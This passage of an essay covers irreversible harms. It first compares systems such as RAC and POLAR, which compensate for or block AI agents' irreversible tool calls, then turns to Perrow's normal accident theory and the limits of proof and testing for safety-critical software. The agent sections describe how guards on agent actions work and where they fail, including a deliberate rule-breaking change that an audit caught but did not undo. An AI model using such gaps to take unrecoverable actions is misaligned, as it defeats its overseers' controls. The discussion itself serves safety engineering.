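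Stopping at that point prevents further damage, but the first effect remains. In one deliberate attack, altered software caused a change that the rules did not permit. An independent check of the records detected the violation but did not prevent or reverse the change.

### Compensating for an agent's actions

Perera and colleagues adapt the saga to agents. An ordinary saga follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes. Their system, RAC, therefore logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and calls a compensating tool for each completed action. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, or RAC can use a language model to work this out.

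On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent with RAC succeeded in 97 percent of the airline tasks, 100 percent of the retail tasks and 99 percent of the telecom tasks. A similar agent without RAC succeeded in 82, 90 and 45 percent. An agent could also succeed by declining a task and leaving no side effects, so these figures do not measure how often RAC compensated correctly. SagaLLM, an earlier saga-based system, did about as well as RAC on all three sets, although Perera and colleagues had to modify its code to make it run.

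A harder test required an agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, all three systems failed in every run. Three runs are too few to compare the systems reliably, but they show that an agent can fail to complete even a short sequence of cancellations when it has the tools to do so.

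RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no other tool that reverses it. Perera and colleagues adopted this rule because some tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, need no opposite, and an error message for every tool without one would disrupt ordinary work. But an action whose outside effects nobody can reverse has no compensating tool either, so RAC wrongly treats it as having no side effects.

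### Blocking what an agent cannot undo

POLAR takes the opposite approach and restores nothing. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that checks an action before the agent performs it, by searching for a sequence of later actions that would reverse it. It relies on a table, written by hand, of which tools reverse which. Each step in the sequence gets a score *φ* between 0 and 1:

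- An exact reversal scores *w*, which reflects how confident the table's author is in it.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensation that leaves some loss scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the size of the loss.
- An irreversible action or an effect outside the system scores 0.

The whole sequence *π* scores only as much as its weakest step *u*:

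φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR blocks the action if this score is below 0.80. Suppose reversing a change takes two steps. The first is an exact reversal with a *w* of 0.95. The second is a refund with a *w* of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The sequence also scores 0.72, so POLAR blocks the change.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The average reward, a measure of task success, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on retail tasks. One of those five, gpt-oss-120B, dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. An agent that is not allowed to take an irreversible step sometimes cannot do what the customer wants.

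The rewards measure whether the agent completed its task, so they do not show how much harm POLAR prevented. The search also does not prove that a reversal would work, because POLAR checks the table against the current state without trying the reversal. If the table wrongly lists an action with outside effects as reversible, POLAR can allow it.

To compare the four systems, suppose an agent prepares an invoice with the wrong amount and emails it to a customer.

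| System | Response to the mistaken email |
|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Can restore the invoice file, but the email remains sent |
| RPR | Can stop the agent from sending another, if its rules treat the first as an unresolved outside effect |
| RAC | Takes no action if it finds no compensating tool, and counts the email as having no side effects |
| POLAR | Blocks the email in advance if its table lists email as an outside effect, but blocks correct emails too |

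The company could avoid some of these difficulties by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes, so that the agent can still delete it before any outsider sees it. The delay helps only if someone notices the wrong amount in that time, and it is no use for messages that have to arrive immediately.

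## Whether such accidents are inevitable

When people cannot undo a loss, safety depends on preventing the accident. Perrow thought that prevention must eventually fail in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however well people run it. His argument has four premises:

1. Small failures are unavoidable.
2. Nobody can foresee all the ways in which small failures may combine.
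3. Tight coupling lets a bad combination spread before anyone can correct it.
4. Added safeguards make the system more complex, so they create new ways to fail.

Hopkins (1999) objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's argument covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's own estimates support this, but the argument could still be correct about those accidents.

### Small failures

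In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Faults can lie in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and staff testified that at times they would expect to find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason. Perrow reported in 1981 that ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months.

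Better management could have prevented many such failures. At Three Mile Island, for example, staff had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident, in violation of federal regulations. But the argument that such accidents are inevitable requires only that some failures will always remain. Similarly, hardly anyone types a thousand pages without making an error, even though a typist can avoid any particular one.

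Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable may not depend on the premise that components will fail. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when every component works, if the components interact unsafely. The trading firms' safety thresholds interacted this way in the 2010 Flash Crash. Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion, but their point supports it, because it implies that even perfect components would not make a complex system safe.

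### Unforeseen combinations

A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, and 1,000 parts can form more than 41 billion sets of four. Most of these sets would be harmless, but engineers cannot examine them all, and operators cannot practise for them all. According to Perrow's 1981 article, the nuclear industry officially divided accidents into simple and complex ones and trained operators only for the simple ones.

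Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers do not need to foresee every cause of an accident. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink. Engineers can likewise start from the loss they want to avoid and rule out whole classes of accident. This works best when the same response is safe in every case. Keeping the cooling water on, which the reactor builder's instructions favoured after Three Mile Island, was not safe in every case.

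Dulac and colleagues also describe the space shuttle, whose engineers knew that they did not fully understand it. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup. At any time, over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with problems that engineers had not completely resolved. Foam had been falling from its external tank for two decades, and every attempt to fix this had failed.

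Hopkins (2001) challenges the premise through Perrow's main example. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, he argues that it was not, and attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information. He adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

Perrow's own account contains strong evidence for this reading. Babcock & Wilcox built the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. One of its engineers investigated the similar accident at Davis-Besse in 1977 and urged the company to warn every plant with such equipment against cutting back the emergency cooling water too soon. His superiors took up the warning and sent it to the division that dealt with customers, where it sat for months. An engineer then met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about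 it. The manager replied, roughly, that there was no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer could not tell which danger the manager meant and did not pursue it. The company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow denies that this was a simple failure of communication, because the manager's office had other work that seemed more urgent. Operators would also have had to remember the warning and recognise that it applied to the accident they were facing.

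Hopkins has the better case about Three Mile Island. Engineers had identified the dangerous combination, and a letter to the plants could have prevented much of the damage. If every missed warning counts as visible only in hindsight, no evidence could show that an accident was foreseeable. But his reading does not refute the general premise, because a company could act on every warning and still have an accident caused by a combination nobody had noticed.

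### Too little time to correct them

From 1987, researchers including Todd La Porte, Consolini, Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied "high-reliability organisations", their term for organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Their examples included two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises what high reliability researchers thought kept some organisations safe. These organisations put safety first, learned from small errors and distrusted simple explanations. In a crisis they relied on front-line workers who knew the equipment, even if those workers had to improvise or get round a foolish rule. Weick also argued that a shared "culture of reliability" could make an organisation centralised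 and decentralised at once, which Perrow had doubted. If these researchers are right, trained people can correct failures in time even in a tightly coupled system.

Dulac and colleagues answer that the main examples, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, with limited and carefully controlled handovers between them, and it keeps different kinds of traffic in different airspace. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights. The examples are not very complex either, since La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

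The evidence of high reliability is also open to question. Roberts proposed classing an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous activity could fail at almost any second, so an organisation with daily accidents could pass this test. They prefer accident rates, by which landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

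A low number of reported incidents can also be misleading. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found a correlation of −0.82 between reported incidents and deaths, with higher fatality rates at sites that reported fewer incidents. Some of those sites may have underreported incidents, which would make a low number of reports even weaker evidence of safety.

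If analysts call a system loosely coupled because it has few accidents, the reply about loose coupling means that no safe system can count against Perrow's theory. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow concedes that he may have inferred some systems' coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and he sees no way to avoid "this possible circularity". The reply is sound for air traffic control, because anyone can see its sectors and the spacing between aircraft without looking at accident records. High-reliability research therefore lacks a clear example of a complex, tightly coupled system that good organisation has made safe, though this does not prove that good organisation would fail in one.

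### Safeguards that cause accidents

The Fermi reactor near Monroe, Michigan, was a demonstration plant cooled by molten sodium. An advisory committee on reactor safety had insisted on an extra safety device made of zirconium sheet. The builders did not secure it well enough against the flow of sodium, and it did not appear on the blueprints. In 1966 the flow tore a piece loose, which blocked the coolant, and part of the core overheated and melted.

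The *Book Review* from Ohio University, which summarises Perrow's account, reports damage to four fuel subassemblies, two of which had welded together. Some later analyses suggested operator error, although the plant had no clear procedure for such an event. An earlier emergency shutdown might have done more damage through the shock of sudden cooling.

The accident shows that a safeguard can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence that safeguards produce system accidents, because Perrow classed it as a component-failure accident. It also cannot show that safeguards do more harm than good, because that would require counting the accidents they prevent.

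The best support for this premise comes from redundancy, the use of backups. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on 1 in 10,000 occasions. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together on about 1 in 925. The second pump still helps, but an owner who assumes the failures are independent will greatly overestimate how much.

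Trusting a backup can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Confidence in the second seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too. Safety procedures can also become too complex. Dekker and Pitzer report that BP warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively, two years before the blowout at its Macondo oil well killed 11 people.

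Dulac and colleagues accept most of Perrow's case against redundancy but deny that redundancy is the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks that block dangerous actions. Plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors without giving operators anything more to watch. Many of these measures make a system simpler.

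This is the most damaging objection to the premise, though it is unfair to say that Perrow considered only redundancy, since he also proposed redesigning or abandoning dangerous systems. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he also narrowed his criticism of safeguards, arguing that designers should include safety measures from the start because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. The zirconium sheet at Fermi was such an addition.

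### From possible to inevitable

The four premises show at most that an accident is always possible. Whether one is inevitable depends on how likely it is each year and for how long people run the system. If the yearly chance is *p* and stays the same, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, it has about a 4 percent chance of an accident over 40 years. A hundred such plants running for 50 years have a 99 percent chance of at least one. An accident can therefore be almost certain in an industry even when it is unlikely at any one plant.

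This result depends on the yearly chance of an accident staying the same. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the yearly chances never add up to more than 10 percent, however long the system runs. Perrow in effect assumed a steady rate in his 1981 article. American nuclear plants had already had at least sixteen other serious accidents or near accidents, and he expected about sixteen more in the next five years.

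By 2001 he was less certain, and conceded that nuclear plants might eventually become simpler or more loosely coupled, as most other such systems had. On that view, accidents are inevitable only in a system that stays complex and tightly coupled for long enough.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

Testing the theory requires measuring interactive complexity and tight coupling without looking at the accident record. Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow's concepts were too poorly defined for anyone to tell what the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow gives a whole industry one place on his chart, although engineers in the same industry can choose very different designs. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, but they report that engineers use conservative, loosely coupled designs for spacecraft.

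They also find that accident rates do not match the chart. Commercial aircraft are in its dangerous corner but have very few accidents, while mining is in a safer area and has historically been very dangerous. This comparison is not quite fair to Perrow, who predicted more system accidents in that corner, not more accidents of every kind, and attributed most mining accidents to ordinary component failures. A fair test would count system accidents separately, which is difficult while the definition remains vague.

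Frederick Wolf made the most direct attempt at measurement in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which applied a statistical test to a single class of high-risk systems. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes the method Wolf used in a 2000 study of refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where they connect and where operators monitor or control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity representing the greatest number of states the refinery could be in.

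Refineries that were highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's view that the two properties are dangerous. It is weaker support for his explanation that unforeseen interactions cause the accidents, because a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places that can leak, which alone could produce more releases. Sammarco also notes that the index applies only to refineries.

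Wolf (2002), *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to each refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances (*p* = 0.01). Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, owners could pay for some of the slack their refineries lack.

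Sammarco tested whether complexity makes a system harder to understand. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system and rate how predictable, observable and usable it was. All three ratings fell as complexity rose. He also tried 15 measures based on diagrams of which parts depended on which, such as the number of independent paths from one point to another. Five were related to people's ratings. The experiment supports the link between complexity and slow diagnosis, but it only recorded opinions of a lighting system and did not examine accidents.

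None of these studies tests whether such accidents are inevitable. They can show that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more frequent, but engineers might still be able to keep reducing the accident rate.

### The record of nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system in a 1993 book. He compared what Perrow and the high-reliability researchers would each predict. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. Sagan attributed much of this to the limits of human reasoning and to groups that put their own interests ahead of safety. He later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

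Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as evidence either that the weapons system was lucky or that its defences worked. They wrote in 2009 that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years.

Sixty years without a detonation is stronger evidence against a high risk than against a moderate one. If the chance of a detonation had been 5 percent every year, the probability of going 60 years without one would have been about 5 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 55 percent. The record therefore cannot show whether the system is safe or has a 1 percent chance of disaster every year.

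Sagan's explanation also differs from Perrow's original one by adding group interests and power, which Hopkins argues replaces the theory instead of extending it. He has a point, because an organisation might change its incentives without changing its machinery. Perrow answers that risky systems magnify these organisational weaknesses, so ordinary safety efforts have less effect. Sagan's cases are strong evidence that good organisation is hard to achieve, but they do not show that the structure of the weapons system made accidents certain.

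### Decoupling as a remedy

Perrow and his engineering critics agree that loosening the connections between parts makes a system safer. In air traffic control, this can be done by spacing aircraft farther apart, but each route then carries less traffic. Aircraft flying along a route at speed *v*, a distance *d* apart, are separated by a time *d*/*v*, and the route carries *v*/*d* aircraft per unit of time. At 8 miles a minute and 8 miles apart, the gap is one minute and the route carries 60 aircraft an hour. Doubling the distance gives controllers two minutes but halves the traffic to 30 aircraft an hour. More routes can restore the capacity if there is room for them.

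In his 1999 article, Perrow proposed dividing complex systems into units connected by monitored links, though he accepted that this would be inefficient. He also preferred inelegant, robust designs to elegant, sensitive ones, although engineers tend to value elegance.

The monitoring matters because loose coupling, as Perrow wrote in 1981, "muffles warnings". Three Mile Island was tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to other plants, which is partly why the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached it. A good link would let information through but stop failures from spreading.

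The drawbacks of decoupling vary widely. Perrow reports that Canada's CANDU reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. American utilities had enlarged a small naval design to produce cheaper power. By contrast, he sees no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant, where a power failure could turn it into a second source of radiation.

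Some coupling comes from nature. The Ohio University review notes, for example, that a reactor's remaining heat after a shutdown follows much the same timetable in every design. Leveson and colleagues distinguish such natural processes from the machinery people build around them. Designers cannot stop the heat, but they can give operators more time to deal with it, as other firms did with steam generators that boiled dry more slowly than those at Three Mile Island.

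In other cases the purpose of the system requires speed. An aircraft carrier that can cancel flights in a peacetime exercise may have to launch them in a war and lose the slack that made it safe. Competition can have the same effect more gradually. Perrow describes private firms under pressure to run plants "hotter, faster, bigger", and Wolf's results suggest that tight budgets remove slack too.

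Some systems have more slack than anyone planned. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together. Perrow writes that many failures occurred, including in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, but that they stayed isolated. This reassured him about large networks, though engineers had repaired many systems beforehand and people everywhere were watching for trouble.

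### Inevitable and unrecoverable accidents

Perrow uses "inevitable" in two senses. He calls system accidents inevitable because a complex, tightly coupled system will have one sooner or later. In *Accidents, Normal* he also writes that a failure in part of a dam may not be correctable, "making an accident inevitable". There he means that nobody can stop the accident once it has begun, although the dam might have stood forever if that part had not failed.

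Proving that failures are inevitable, in the sense that they will keep happening, does not prove that they will cause a permanent loss. The ammonia plants that shut down 10 or 11 times a year were certain to shut down again, but their operators could restart them.

Perrow considered the gas leak at Bhopal clearly avoidable, yet by his figures it killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. An organisation that rejects his argument that some accidents are inevitable still has to plan for accidents like this one, because an avoidable accident may happen anyway.

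Even an accident that nobody can stop need not become a catastrophe. Perrow notes that for decades hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, but only one such disaster occurred. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but they lacked the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as a wind blowing towards many people who had no warning. Much of this was luck. For example, the Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

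Warning is a condition that people can control. The Vaiont dam disaster in Italy came without warning and, by Perrow's count, killed 3,000 people. People below the Teton dam in the United States had a few hours' notice before it collapsed, and only a few died. By then nobody could save the dam, but most of the people below it had time to leave.

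## What verification can and cannot rule out

Verification means showing, by proof, test or analysis, that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the specification and its assumptions fit the world in which the system will operate. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe verification as checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. A bridge that can carry the 20 tonnes in its specification passes verification even if the lorries on that road weigh 40 tonnes, and it takes validation to find that mistake.

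### Proof, testing and hazard analysis

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the processor and memory. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. No request from another program can make this code access memory past the end of its data, as CrowdStrike's software did in 2024.

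The proof assumes that the processor, the compiler (which turns C code into machine instructions) and a few hundred lines of low-level code work correctly. Later work extended the proof to the machine instructions, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the processor. The original project took about 20 person-years, even though its designers had deliberately kept the program small. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only for systems whose designers have planned for it.

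Testing examines the real system, including the processor and compiler, but only on the inputs that testers try. Engineers can learn a lot from a few tests of a physical structure, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle inputs of 30 and 40 correctly and crash at 37. Engineers can't overbuild software either, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of a known stress.

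Hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. Engineers then redesign the system to remove a hazard, or add controls. The analysis can expose a dangerous requirement, whereas a proof or a test would only confirm that the system meets it. But it covers only what the analysts think of, and they can misuse failure estimates. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply together several low estimates of the probability that a component will fail, sometimes taken on the manufacturer's word, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small.

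### When every part meets its requirements

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars in December 1999 and sent no signal after its descent. It was supposed to land using rocket engines, and each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground so the engines could shut off. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a review board found compelling evidence that the engines had shut off too soon.

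The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly register a touchdown. The software stored that signal, which would have made it stop the engines when it began to act on the sensors at about 40 metres. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the impact at about 50 mph. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and the fall would have lasted only seconds, so nobody could have intervened.

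Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, counts this as a system accident because the components met their specified requirements. The sensors responded to a movement of the legs, and the software stopped the engines when it had a touchdown signal. The software was not required to discard signals caused by the legs unfolding, so testing it against its requirements would have found nothing wrong.

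The Los Angeles Times called the cause a software flaw, which is also defensible. The mission needed software that ignored the early signal, so whether the software was faulty depends on which document counts as its specification. Leveson attributed the error to how engineers had divided the system's functions among its parts. The explanation is still an inference, since no flight data confirmed it and the board could not exclude other causes, but the design was flawed whether or not the flaw destroyed this lander.

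Two parts can also be correct individually but incompatible. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which was labelled R on their chart. Entering R in the aircraft's navigation computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The chart and the computer's database each named beacons consistently, but no worldwide standard required the names to match.

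Engineers can narrow this gap by verifying the whole system. An attempt to prove that the lander's engines keep running until it reaches the ground would have failed and exposed the stored signal, provided that the model included the jolt. But someone must first think of the property to prove and think to include the jolt in the model.

### How much testing would be enough

Regulators often ask for a number, such as fewer than one failure in a million hours. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* times an hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then

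e^(−λT)

If *λ* is high enough to make this probability less than 5 percent, a run without failure would have been very unlikely, and statisticians can reject that value with 95 percent confidence. The borderline value satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *T* hours without failure is about

3/T

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 10,000 units at once |
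|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for airliners of one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion hours, although the official figure excluded software faults. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

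Two papers published in 1993 showed that, in general, testing cannot establish such low rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

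Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for another *t* hours after *T* hours without failure is

T/(T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, this observer would first have to see a billion of them.

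These calculations also assume that the program doesn't fail during the test. If it does, programmers have to change it, and the change may introduce a new fault, so much of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

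### Ways round the testing limit

Computers are now fast enough to simulate much of the testing. If 10,000 simulators each ran at 100 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has helped. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the oracle overlooks some dangerous kind of error, passing four months of tests will not reduce that chance.

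Systems that rarely have to act take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target is about 32 years for a system that handles one input an hour, but 16 days for one that handles one input a month. This helps with systems such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, though the targets there have become stricter. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the proposed British EPR reactor required a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the earlier Sizewell B. By the same reasoning as for hours, showing this takes 3 billion simulated emergencies without a failure, instead of 30 million.

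Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. As with duplicate pumps, the benefit depends on that independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

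More testing doesn't settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

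Engineers also bring prior evidence, such as a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion of a development method and sees it succeed in all of *n* projects. The probability that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which can be a serious mistake. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended a new subsystem of the 737 MAX by pointing to the subsystem's performance in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

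Industrial standards rely heavily on good practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one such standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the standard's users could not agree on how reliable a program is if its makers have followed the recommended practices.

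Proof is a better option because it can support the claim that a program has no faults. If engineers are justifiably 90 percent sure of this, the chance of any failure across the whole fleet is at most 10 percent, however long the aircraft fly. That matches the airliner requirement above without any testing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini saw definite advantages in this kind of evidence, particularly for long-lived systems.

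The 90 percent is hard to justify. Proofs may contain errors, and they describe a model of the product rather than the product itself. Nobody was systematically recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The seL4 proof is good evidence that this has changed for at least one kind of program, though the kernel is much smaller than an airliner's software.

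None of this sets a fixed numerical limit, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed one. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bound from testing is not low enough for avionics. More elaborate arguments also have a poor record. Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to permit operation are "so often wrong".

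### When a reasonable belief is false

Tests can mislead if the testers share a false belief with the designers. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away from Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, records 95 people aboard. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured.

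*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how the fuselage should have contained the damage. Engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. If inspectors missed one, metal "tear straps" divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap should have changed direction, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade.

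Boeing had tested these beliefs. It drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the cycles in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks.

But that test section was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft was built in 1969, flew in warm, salty air and had flaws in the bonding between its metal sheets. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many rivets in a row, then suddenly joined into one crack more than 40 inches long, which the straps could not stop. Testing 10,000 new sections in parallel for a year would not have shown this, because each section would have aged only one year. The 3/*T* rule assumes a constant failure rate, so it also does not apply to corroding metal.

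Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technological assumption proves false although people had good reasons to hold it. He contrasts it with Perrow's normal accident:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Small failures combine in an unforeseen way | A well-founded belief is wrong |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
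| Same accident again | Unlikely | Likely in other systems of the same design |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new about the parts | That a theory or design needs correcting |

Engineers can learn from an epistemic accident and protect later passengers, but only if enough evidence survives. When metal fatigue brought down a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, the wreck was lost at sea and investigators could not find the cause. Another Comet crashed for the same reason a few months later.

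Downer argues that such accidents are unavoidable because engineers have to build on theories that may be wrong. The official findings make this less convincing for Aloha. *Boeing 737-200*, from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that investigators found the probable cause to be the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect significant fatigue damage and separation of the bonded sheets. Airways' *Aloha Airlines Flight 243* quotes their criticism of the FAA for not requiring inspection of all the joints that Boeing had proposed inspecting. People knew that these joints could crack, and better inspections might have prevented the accident.

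Downer replies that American accident reports tend to apportion blame, and that the cracks became a clear warning only in hindsight. His argument is more convincing about the straps than about the inspections. The straps were meant to protect the aircraft when inspectors missed something, and the belief that they would was wrong no matter how well the airline did its maintenance.

Verification had failed to rule out the accident, but the pilots still had control of the aircraft. They made an emergency descent, reached Kahului airport on Maui about as fast as they dared, and landed, saving everyone except the flight attendant.

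### Letting an unverified controller act

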